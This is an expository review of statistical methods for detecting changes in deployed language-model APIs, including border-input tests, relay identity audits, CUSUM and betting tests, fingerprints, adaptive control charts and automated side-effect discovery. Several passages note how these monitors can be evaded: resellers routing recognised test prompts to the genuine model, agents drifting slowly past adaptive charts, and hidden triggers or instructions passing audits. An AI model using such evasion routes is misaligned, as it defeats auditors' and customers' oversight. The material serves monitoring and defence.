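Logprob tracking was still more accurate, but its price advantage is smaller at similar request rates. B3IT's $2.20 a year pays for 15 requests an hour, enough for a complete test, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for only one. Ten logprob requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

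### Border inputs on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints that served 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one on 73% of endpoints and at least five on 66%. Doubling the number of prompts raised these figures to 76% and 69%. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the results mostly describe cheaper models.

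Border inputs seldom carry over from one model to another. A border input for one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one for another provider's copy of the same model, but only 1.07 times for a different model. Border inputs also depend on the serving system. In an earlier search, the researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Anthropic served it, but none among nearly 5,000 prompts when Amazon did.

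The auditor therefore has to search each endpoint separately and may have to search again after every change. To avoid this, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes a fixed set of prompts for all endpoints. The search is cheap, though. Initialization cost less than half a cent for each endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues went on to monitor.

They monitored 53 endpoints, drawn from an earlier list of 93, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. At these endpoints' prices, hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

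Public records confirm one of the eight changes. Together AI's changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company had announced the switch, but a developer who missed the announcement would have received answers from the new model under the old name. Two other alarms involved copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 from Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected its own copy of that model to a newer version on 23 January, so the other two providers may have done something similar.

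In the searches, the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit as the temperature approached zero, but jumped to a different value at exactly zero. Some services presumably have special code for a temperature of zero, but Chauvin does not think this should cause the jump, which remains unexplained. An auditor should at least use the same temperature in both stages, because switching from 0.01 to 0 could look like a change in the model.

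### Cheap tests of a model's identity

B3IT and logprob tracking compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't detect that it was serving the wrong model from the start. For that, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the advertised model. Bruckner measured how many short answers such a check requires, using ten tasks, such as naming a random number or colour, in four languages. This gave 40 prompts. He set the threshold so that the test rejected genuine models as often as it accepted impostors, and reported this shared error rate:

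| Prompts used | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

A check using 15 answers to each of 16 prompts costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents. But the error rates come from comparing two halves of the same set of answers. When Bruckner used a different provider's copy of the model as the reference, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

The October 2026 test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* uses more answers to fewer prompts. It applies a chi-squared test to each of five prompts, then combines the p-values p₁ to p₅:

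C = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(C)/π

Here π is the constant 3.14159…. The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. Unlike Fisher's method, this calculation remains approximately valid when the tests are correlated.

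An audit with 50 answers per prompt cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis. The auditor also has to collect 5,000 reference answers for each model, which cost $0.06 to $0.96 but can be reused. With 50 answers per prompt, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for all four models. With ten answers per prompt, it was right about 98% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and about 92% for GLM-5.3.

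If a reseller sends only some requests to a cheaper model, an auditor can estimate that share from the same set of answers. In simulations where the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. The simulations assumed that the reseller chose requests at random, but a reseller that recognised the test prompts could send them all to the genuine model.

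Models that reason before they answer are a problem for all these cheap tests, because a model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before the single token the test needs. B3IT can use the first word of the reasoning if the service reveals it, but the search failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid it. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he could not turn off, and several leading chat models that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer without showing any reasoning. The relay test turned reasoning off where it could and otherwise used the lowest setting, so it might miss a provider's change to how a model reasons at its normal setting.

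### The price of sensitivity

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning can also detect changes that no customer would notice. If a provider moves a model to a new kind of GPU, slightly different rounding may break a tie and make a border input return the same token every time. Replacing the model with a worse one can have the same effect. The size of the shift doesn't show which change happened, because even a tiny change in the scores can move a border input from an even split to a single answer.

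Chauvin and colleagues defend this sensitivity by arguing that any systematic change can affect an application or make research harder to reproduce, so providers should disclose it. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a developer who receives an alarm still has to find out whether the answers have got worse. The developer can use the cheap test to decide when to run a more expensive one. At the GPT-4.1 prices used above, a full comparison on the 100 algebra questions costs about 75 cents. Running it only after an alarm, at the observed rate of about one a year per endpoint, would cost less than a dollar a year, compared with $332 for hourly sampling. The developer would need saved answers from before the change, and questions from the application itself would be more useful than algebra.

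Changes to the system message have less predictable effects. The relay study kept the model the same but altered its instructions or sampling settings in up to 26 ways, and ran 100 audits for each combination of model and alteration. Minor alterations included a neutral system message and a slightly different temperature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under every minor alteration tested on it, but the other three models were often rejected under some minor alterations.

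Larger alterations, such as a new persona or an instruction to prefer the last option, usually caused models to fail the audit. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under these alterations, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash each passed all 100 audits under at least one of them. A passed audit therefore doesn't rule out hidden instructions, even ones that would matter to users.

Single-token tests can also miss changes that appear only later in an answer. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that saves money at busy times by making the model more likely to end its answers early. Customers would get shorter answers, but the first token would stay the same.

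## Continuous monitoring, false alarms and tolerated change

Tests that use few resources make it practical to check a model every day or even every hour, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Continuous monitoring therefore needs different statistical methods from a single comparison of two samples. It also needs a rule for how much change to accept, because a product changes as its developers improve it.

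### Testing again and again

If a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests on an unchanged system is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Over a year, the same monitor would raise about 18 false alarms. An engineer could use the Bonferroni correction, which would lower the threshold for each of the 30 tests to 0.17%. But each test would then have less power, and the engineer would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

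Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each day's data separately, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't prevent them. A standard 5% test repeated after each of 30 equal batches has about a 28% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and if it runs forever it will eventually raise one.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often a common check on a language-model judge raises false alarms. The check compares the judge's recent grades with human grades, repeating a test at the 5% level after every new grade. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm on 75% of streams of assistant answers and 67% of streams of summaries. When Li introduced a change to the assistant-answer streams, the first alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs.

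### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", replaces the separate tests with one running score. For each new observation xₜ, the score is

Cₜ = max(Cₜ₋₁, 0) + ln[ p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ) ]

Here p₀ is the probability of the observation if nothing has changed, and p₁ is its probability after the change the monitor is meant to detect. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the support assistant normally refuses 2% of requests, and the monitor is looking for a rise to 4%. Each refusal adds ln(0.04/0.02) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the score. Each request that the assistant answers adds ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.0206, so it takes about 34 answered requests to cancel out one refusal. At a refusal rate of 2%, the score tends to fall, but the maximum in the formula stops it from building up a large negative balance. At 4%, it rises by an average of

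0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079

per request. With a threshold of ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5, the monitor detects the change after roughly 11.5/0.0079 ≈ 1,450 requests. This threshold also guarantees an average of at least 100,000 requests between false alarms.

At 1,000 requests a month, CUSUM would detect the change in about six weeks, with more than eight years between false alarms on average. The earlier permutation test had a 70% chance of detecting the same change after one month, but would raise a false alarm about every 20 months. The comparison slightly favours CUSUM, because the calculation assumes that the engineer knows the normal rate is exactly 2% and has correctly guessed the new one.

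If the refusal rate rises only to 3%, the same monitor needs more than 6,000 requests to detect the change. One solution is to run several CUSUM scores, each tuned to a different new rate, and average them before taking the logarithm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that this average keeps the guarantee on false alarms. It also takes little computing power, since each score needs only a constant amount of memory, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) points out.

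CUSUM can also work within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a version with a learned score to detect when a model starts making unsupported statements. When this version detected the start of such a passage, it took 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler method with the same false alarm rate.

### Tests by betting

The guarantee of 100,000 requests has a simple explanation in terms of gambling. Imagine that a new gambler arrives with one dollar before every request, and that all the gamblers keep betting that the refusal rate is 4%. A refusal doubles their money, and an answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

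0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

so the bets are fair. After n requests, the gamblers have brought n dollars and together still hold n dollars on average.

The CUSUM score is the logarithm of the richest gambler's wealth. The richest gambler can't hold more than all of them together, and fair bets don't increase the total on average. If N is the number of requests before the alarm and M is the richest gambler's wealth at that point, then

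100,000 ≤ E[M] ≤ E[N]

Shin and colleagues prove this in general and warn that the threshold can be very conservative for CUSUM. In the refusal example, a standard approximation gives a true average of more than 15 million requests between false alarms. Lowering the threshold to about 6.5 would still give an average of about 100,000 and roughly halve the detection time, but only if the normal rate really is 2% and the requests are independent.

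Following a single gambler who starts with one dollar gives a different kind of test. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed, such as this gambler's wealth. A result called Ville's inequality puts a limit on how often such a gambler gets lucky:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An alarm set at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how often the analyst looks or when they stop. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

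A single gambler works better for an audit with a clear starting point than for permanent monitoring. After 10,000 normal requests, the gambler's log wealth would have fallen by about 63. If the refusal rate then doubled, the gambler would need about 8,400 more requests to reach 20 dollars. CUSUM avoids this delay because new gamblers keep arriving, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which the gamblers' starting amounts total no more than one dollar. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the delay grows only logarithmically with the time before the change.

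The figures for the refusal example assume that requests are independent. The false-alarm guarantees need a slightly weaker condition, that the next request has at most a 2% chance of refusal whatever has happened so far. As with the permutation test, one customer who keeps repeating a refused request breaks that condition, and seventeen refusals in a row would push the CUSUM score from zero past 11.5.

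### Alarming only above a tolerance

Developers may want an alarm only if one particular behaviour changes by more than they can accept. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a betting test for this, which they call behavioural shift auditing. For each prompt, the test does the following:

1. It gets one answer from the baseline model and one from the current model.
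2. A scoring program rates both answers for one property, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. Call the scores b and b′.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½.
4. The test multiplies its wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the test raises an alarm. Otherwise it retrains the network on all the scores so far and moves on to the next prompt.

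The network learns to give higher numbers to scores typical of the baseline model, so the wealth grows if the network can distinguish the two models. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) any allowed network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never more than 1, so the wealth is not expected to grow.

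Suppose, for simplicity, that φ(b) − φ(b′) were 0.08 for every prompt. With a tolerance of 0.03, the wealth would grow by about 4.8% per prompt and reach 20 after 64 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.07, reaching 20 would take about 430 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.08, the wealth would shrink and the test would never raise an alarm.

Richter and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, and translation quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation:

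| Comparison | Tolerance | Prompts per run | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: three models, each against itself | 0 | up to 4,000 | 24 per model | under 5% |
| Toxicity: Llama 3 8B against copies with safety training removed | 0 | up to 2,000 | 48 per copy | almost 80% even for the most similar copies |
| Toxicity: Llama 3 8B against five copies trained on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | up to 4,000 | 24 per copy | 100% |
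| Translation: Llama 3 8B against Aya 23 8B | 0.0072 | 100 | 32 | nearly all |
| Translation: Llama 3 70B against Aya 23 35B | 0.0604 | up to 600 | 10 | none |

The results in the third row matter in practice because the developer of those copies would not have been trying to change their toxicity. One copy, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less.

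The false alarm rates are imprecise, since 24 runs would produce no false alarms about 29% of the time even if the true rate were 5%. In a separate comparison, the betting test raised one false alarm in 24 runs on Llama and none on Mistral or Gemma. Repeating a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the growing data raised two on Llama, none on Mistral and two on Gemma. These counts are weak evidence that the betting test raises fewer false alarms, although its mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the experiment. The repeated test may have raised fewer false alarms than expected because both samples were responses to the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than the test assumes.

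The tolerance is hard to choose because the distance is not in units of toxicity or translation quality. Richter and colleagues used familiar changes as a guide. They set the tolerance of 0.0038 to the distance they estimated after changing only Llama's sampling settings, and based the translation tolerances on the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. But the estimated distance between two models can keep rising as the network gets more training data, so a tolerance estimated from a few thousand answers may be too strict or too lenient for a test of another size.

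The last row of the table shows how large a change a tolerance can permit. Adding examples to the prompt raised the average BLEU score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, which made the tolerance large. The test therefore allowed Aya's average of 0.123, which is 55% higher than Llama's score without the examples. The distance is the same in either direction, so the same tolerance could permit a drop from 0.123 to 0.079, a loss of about a third.

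Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed to detect very isolated changes, such as behaviour set off by a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. The test also needs answers from the baseline model, so an outside auditor should save some before the provider retires that model.

### Fingerprints for endpoints

A customer who doesn't know which property might change can monitor a broader representation of the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, published in March 2026, describes a system called Stability Monitor that does this. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns the answers into embeddings, which together form a fingerprint. It compares each new fingerprint X with a baseline Y by calculating the energy distance for each prompt and adding up the results:

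2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The energy distance is twice the average distance between old and new answers, minus the average distance among the old answers and the average distance among the new ones. It is closely related to MMD but doesn't require choosing a bandwidth.

A permutation test gives a p-value for each new fingerprint, which the monitor converts into an e-value so that it can combine evidence over time. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.0001 into 50 and a p-value of 0.5 into about 0.7. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

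All the comparisons share one baseline, so they are not independent. If the baseline sample is unusual, every later p-value will tend to be too low, and multiplying the e-values will overstate the evidence. Averaging the e-values is safe under any dependence, but evidence builds up more slowly.

In controlled tests with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected a new model family, a new model version, different serving software and 8-bit weights at the first fingerprint after each change. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. A single comparison would probably have missed this change, so accumulating evidence helped.

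The results on commercial services were harder to interpret. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's copy of Kimi K2 registered as a change, while none did for the copy served by Moonshot, the model's developer. This is more likely because requests went to differently configured machines, which soon made each new baseline out of date, than because DeepInfra replaced the model every few hours. In December, the provider Parasail confirmed one detected change, saying it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

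### When observations depend on one another

Stability Monitor sends the same prompts each time, but a company monitoring real conversations has no such control. Xie describes each interaction in a log as a prompt P, a response R and any feedback U from the user or a tool. The next prompt may depend on everything that came before, and so may the response:

Rₜ | Pₜ, history ~ Qₜ( · | Pₜ, history)

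The distribution Qₜ covers the whole system, not only the model. Many standard guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the observations are equally likely in any order. These include the guarantees for the conformal p-values used to flag unusual prompts. Conversations violate this assumption because users rephrase failed questions, tools return results that shape later requests, and documents change.

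Xie recommends looking for a change in the distribution of a score given its past. Suppose 40% of refusals are normally followed by another because customers repeat the request. A CUSUM could look for a rise in this rate from 40% to 50%. A repeated refusal would then add ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 to the CUSUM instead of 0.69. The team would have to estimate these conditional rates from past logs, and errors in the estimates could bring the false alarms back.

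Xie's article is a discussion without experiments, but Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly a guarantee can fail on dependent data. Their system continually corrected forecasts on five non-text datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use, and a betting test monitored the size of its errors. On artificial data that met the exchangeability assumption, the test raised a false alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although a valid 5% guarantee would have allowed only about seven. CUSUM based on e-values also raised alarms in all 135, even with a threshold of 100,000.

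Some of those alarms may have been correct, since weather and traffic do change. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on 60 artificial datasets with no drift, and the test raised alarms on all of them. The system learned from its own errors, and successive errors overlapped in 95 of their 96 time steps. The experiment does not establish which of these features caused the alarms. Many dashboards have a similar overlap because they use seven-day averages, each of which shares six days with the previous day's average.

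They recommend testing a monitor on clean data and reporting how many alarms it raises. A company could replay several months of logs from a period with no known problems. It should also be careful about automatic responses to alarms. In one of Han and Qu's experiments, each alarm made the system adapt faster, and repeated alarms made a brief spike in its errors about 12 times larger.

Auditors can avoid much of the dependence between samples by drawing prompts at random and sending each in a new conversation, as behavioural shift auditing does. For live traffic, counting whole conversations instead of single requests helps, but conversations can still depend on one another if a customer returns or a news event leads many people to ask similar questions.

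### Baselines that move

Even a monitor with valid statistics has to compare the system with something. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether that standard should stay fixed. A control chart is a tool from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside the limits

μ̂ ± kσ̂

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the average and standard deviation over a reference period, and k is often 3. A fixed chart keeps the same reference period, while an adaptive chart uses the most recent w measurements.

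Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that used GPT-4o-mini and learned by asking one another questions. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. At each step, the researchers summarised the whole group's state as one number, using embeddings of the agents' answers. A fixed chart based on steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms as the agents learned new facts, while an adaptive chart based on the previous 200 steps raised few.

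An adaptive chart can detect a lasting shift for only a limited time, however. Helm and colleagues prove that once every measurement in the window comes from after the shift, the probability of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. Suppose an assistant's daily refusal rate averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, and then jumps to 3%. With k = 3 and a 30-day window, the expected upper limit changes as follows:

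| Day after the jump | Days at 3% in the window | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.75% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.96% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.14% |
| 31 | 30 | 3.75% |

By the third day, a refusal rate of 3% is within the limits, because the new days raise the average and the mixture of old and new rates widens the limits. A team that ignored the first two alarms might never get another one. After a month, the lower limit would be 2.25%, so a return to the normal rate of 2% would probably raise an alarm.

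A gradual rise may never trigger an alarm when the reference comes from recent data, as with a sample that a team updates every month. CUSUM has the same problem if it uses such a reference. It can collect evidence while a shift is entering the window, but not once the window contains only data from after the shift. With a fixed reference, CUSUM would detect the slow rise but raise repeated alarms, as the fixed chart does. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents that change slowly enough can evade an adaptive chart. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between accepting legitimate change and detecting harmful drift.

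The simulated agents were simple, and the proof about lasting shifts assumes independent measurements, which the simulation did not produce. But the loss of sensitivity follows from how an adaptive chart works, so it should affect more complex systems too.

Stability Monitor takes a middle course. It keeps the same baseline until an alarm, so slow drift can build up and eventually trigger one. After the alarm, the new behaviour becomes the baseline, whether it is better or worse.

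Tolerances raise the same problem. If a developer compares each release with the previous one and allows a distance of ε, ten passing releases could together move the model by as much as 10ε.

### When the scorer is wrong

Random errors in the scoring model mostly delay detection. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, their test needed more prompts but eventually detected the altered models about as often as before. Their test also scores both models' answers at the same time, so replacing the scorer can't create a difference between two identical models. Comparing new scores with saved scores from an old scorer could create one.

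Most dashboards compare today's scores with saved ones. If the provider updates the judge, the scores may fall even though the product is as good as before. Li distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the product by using anchors, which are fixed answers that people have already graded. At regular intervals, the current judge grades an anchor again, and a betting test monitors the gap between its grades and the human ones. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed.

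A second betting test monitors the quality of the product. Like the risk monitor of Zhang and colleagues, it combines many cheap labels with a few better ones, but here both kinds come from language models. If only this test raises an alarm, the system attributes the problem to the product. If the anchor test also raises an alarm, either before this one or within a set number of answers after it, the system attributes the problem to the judge.

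Li tested this on assistant answers and on summaries, with 60 runs of 1,200 items for each condition. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Flash was slightly more lenient and raised average grades by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one check for every five items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of the 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. A more lenient judge would not trigger an alarm about the product, but it could hide a real decline.

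In another test, Li told the original judge to grade more strictly, which did make the product look worse. When the system waited up to 300 items for the anchor test, it wrongly attributed the apparent decline to the product in 10 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in none of 120 on summaries. The system needs enough anchors to avoid this error. In a test with an artificially harsh judge, a shorter wait and only 50 anchors, checked once every 20 items, it made this error in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

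In half of the stricter-judge runs, the product had also got worse, and the system still counted "judge" as the right verdict. This is deliberate, because a faulty judge makes the evidence about the product unreliable. But a team that receives this verdict should regrade recent answers with a corrected judge before deciding that the product is fine.

Anchors also go out of date. If the shop extends its refund period to 30 days, an old anchor answer giving 14 days will still have a high human grade. A judge updated with the new policy will mark it down, and the monitor will flag the judge for drift.

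## Explaining a shift in words

A two-sample test can show that an assistant's answers have changed, but the developer still has to find out whether they have become ruder, vaguer or just longer. Clio's named clusters show which topics people ask about. Other methods try to describe in words any difference between two collections of text.

Most of them follow the same procedure. A language model reads some texts from each side and proposes statements that seem truer of one side, such as "apologises before answering". A second model, or a person, then checks each statement on texts that played no part in proposing it. Suppose 30% of May's answers apologise, compared with 12% of April's. The size of the difference is

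V = 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

Some studies report an AUC instead, which here is the probability that the statement fits a random May answer better than a random April one, counting ties as half. If the statement is simply true or false of each text,

AUC = (1 + V)/2

so the apology statement has an AUC of 0.59. An AUC that sounds close to guessing can therefore correspond to a change that customers would notice.

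### Early systems

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) described an early version in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They showed GPT-3, an OpenAI model, five texts from each side and had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They repeated this with different texts until they had 60 candidate statements. Another model then checked each statement on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each side, and the system kept the five statements that best separated the two sides.

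They tested the system on 54 datasets whose two classes people had already described, for example as texts that were or were not about sport. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no checking model produced a description close to the human one for 7% of the datasets. Adding a checking model trained for the task raised this to 31%, training GPT-3 to propose statements raised it to 61%, and using the 175-billion-parameter version raised it to 76%.

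Many researchers had used one dataset to test whether models could recognise subjective sentences. The system described the dataset's two classes more accurately, as film reviews and plot summaries, which is what the dataset's creators had collected. Both descriptions separate the classes, so testing only how well each one separates them could not have shown which was more accurate.

A user may also care about only some of the differences. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a stated goal to the instructions, such as understanding what airline passengers complain about. The researchers tested this on artificial collections that differed in two ways, such as topic and language, with a goal that concerned only one of them. With GPT-4 proposing the statements, the system named the right difference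 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the goal and 8% without the checking model.

They also ran the system on 675 real comparisons, which produced 3,296 statements. They hand-picked 21 that looked likely to pass a check and paid crowd-workers about $1,500 to check them on texts the system had not seen. Thirteen passed, but because of how the 21 were picked, this result can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,296 were true.

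The human checks also showed that the model overestimated differences between groups of texts. It estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary than in reviews of the main airline, while the crowd-workers' judgments gave a difference of 16 points. The model's estimate was higher for all five statements that the paper discusses in detail. Part of the gap probably arose because the system kept statements that had scored well on the same texts it had used to propose them. The model's errors in judging single texts may explain the rest.

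### A pipeline for finding side effects

Developers often change a model for one purpose and want to know what else has changed. In May 2026, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, described an automated way to find out:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups with similar meanings, using embeddings and k-means or the dataset's own categories.
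2. Have the original and the changed model answer every prompt with the same sampling settings.
3. Within each group, set aside some prompts for discovery and the rest for validation.
4. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the discovery prompts, and have it write one statement about how the two models differ.
5. Give another language model the statement, a validation prompt and one answer, without revealing which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.
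6. Test whether the two models' answers get different scores, and correct for the number of statements tested.
7. Have a language model summarise the themes that recur among the statements that passed.

Grouping the prompts helps detect side effects confined to one subject. Suppose a change worsens only financial advice, which 3% of prompts ask for. The difference could be too small to detect across all prompts but obvious within a group of questions about money. However, the pipeline writes only one statement per group, so it could describe a harmless but conspicuous difference, such as shorter answers, and omit a more serious one.

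In step 6, Pope and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every score for one model's answers with every score for the other's. The AUC is the share of these comparisons in which the first model's answer scores higher.

With 135 groups and a 5% threshold, about seven statements would pass by chance even if the two models were identical. To correct for this, the pipeline uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which puts the m p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

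p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

It then accepts the k statements with the smallest p-values. Suppose ten statements have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.040 and five values above 0.1. With q = 0.05, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on, so the first four statements pass. Five would pass with no correction, and only two with the stricter Bonferroni correction. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up no more than 5% of the accepted statements on average.

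### Which side effects it found

Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, then checked whether the pipeline could identify the persona by comparing the model with an unmodified copy. They ran this test four times per persona, each time using prompts from the 35 other personas' categories. In every run, at least one validated statement matched the hidden persona.

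Validation is an easy standard to meet. In a typical run, nearly all 35 statements passed, but only about 65% of the groups produced a match. Statements that did not match usually described related but vaguer traits, and had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the matches. An auditor who did not already know what the researchers had changed would have had a list of statements that all separated the models well, about a third of which did not name the change.

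They then studied three real changes. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on worked reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. For another, they edited ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B. The last was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections: Persona, which covers personality and values; BOLD, which contains openings designed to elicit stereotypes; and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of statements validated over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets:

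| Change | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Ten edited facts | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. It also stayed on topic more, described itself as an AI without personal goals, and rejected harmful requests more consistently. Pope and colleagues suggest that these habits came from DeepSeek-R1 along with its reasoning. But the comparison was with a base model, so training on almost any well-behaved assistant's answers might have had a similar effect.

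The edited model had stranger side effects. It drifted into discussing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and on BOLD prompts it described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so spillover from that edit is plausible. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception, but standard personality tests, which compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, had shown almost no change.

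The model trained to forget Harry Potter left more answers blank or incomplete on BOLD prompts and made more factual errors. The differences were modest. The average AUC was 0.59, about what a statement would score if it were true of 18 percentage points more answers from one model than from the other. No statement passed on the Persona prompts in any of the three runs, which is reassuring about false alarms.

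The number of validated statements is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Editing ten facts produced more validated statements on BOLD than distillation did, although distillation changed the model much more broadly. The count depends heavily on whether the prompts cover what changed. Pope and colleagues also warn that the pipeline may miss rare failures, because it analyses typical answers.

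Validated statements tend to be long, since combining several differences makes it easier to tell the models apart. One statement described the original model as digressive, contradictory and sometimes willing to endorse problematic claims, and the distilled model as methodical, ethical and transparent. The test applies to the whole statement, so a statement can pass because of one accurate clause even if several others are inaccurate. Testing each claim separately would solve this, but the pipeline does not do so. The theme summaries are easier to read, but they are not statistically tested themselves.

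At about nine cents per statement, testing all 200 costs roughly $18. That is affordable after every release, though probably not for hourly monitoring.

### Comparing features from a sparse autoencoder

A different approach starts with a large fixed list of concepts and counts how often each one appears. The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity x at each token as a long list of numbers a, most of them zero:

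a = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′a + b′

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x from the list. Training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each position in the list, called a feature, then tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as text about dogs. A language model reads examples that activate the feature and writes a label for it.

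Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a sparse autoencoder to compare texts from any source. They pass every text through Llama 3.3 70B, which has an autoencoder with 65,536 features, and record which features become active anywhere in the text. For each feature, V is the share of texts in one collection where the feature is active minus the share in the other. A language model then relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and summarises them in up to ten statements, which another model checks.

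Jiang and colleagues compared xAI's Grok 4 with nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok 4 pointed out ambiguities in the question more often, by 20 percentage points, and invited further conversation more often, by 46 points. Across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began offering follow-ups tailored to the conversation. The features also suggested that newer models were more likely to bring objects to life when playing a character. The researchers confirmed this trend with 185 new role-play prompts, on which GPT-5 brought objects to life almost every time.

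Having a language model read and compare all the answers cost two to eight times as much. Using features saves the most when comparing many models, because each text's features only have to be computed once.

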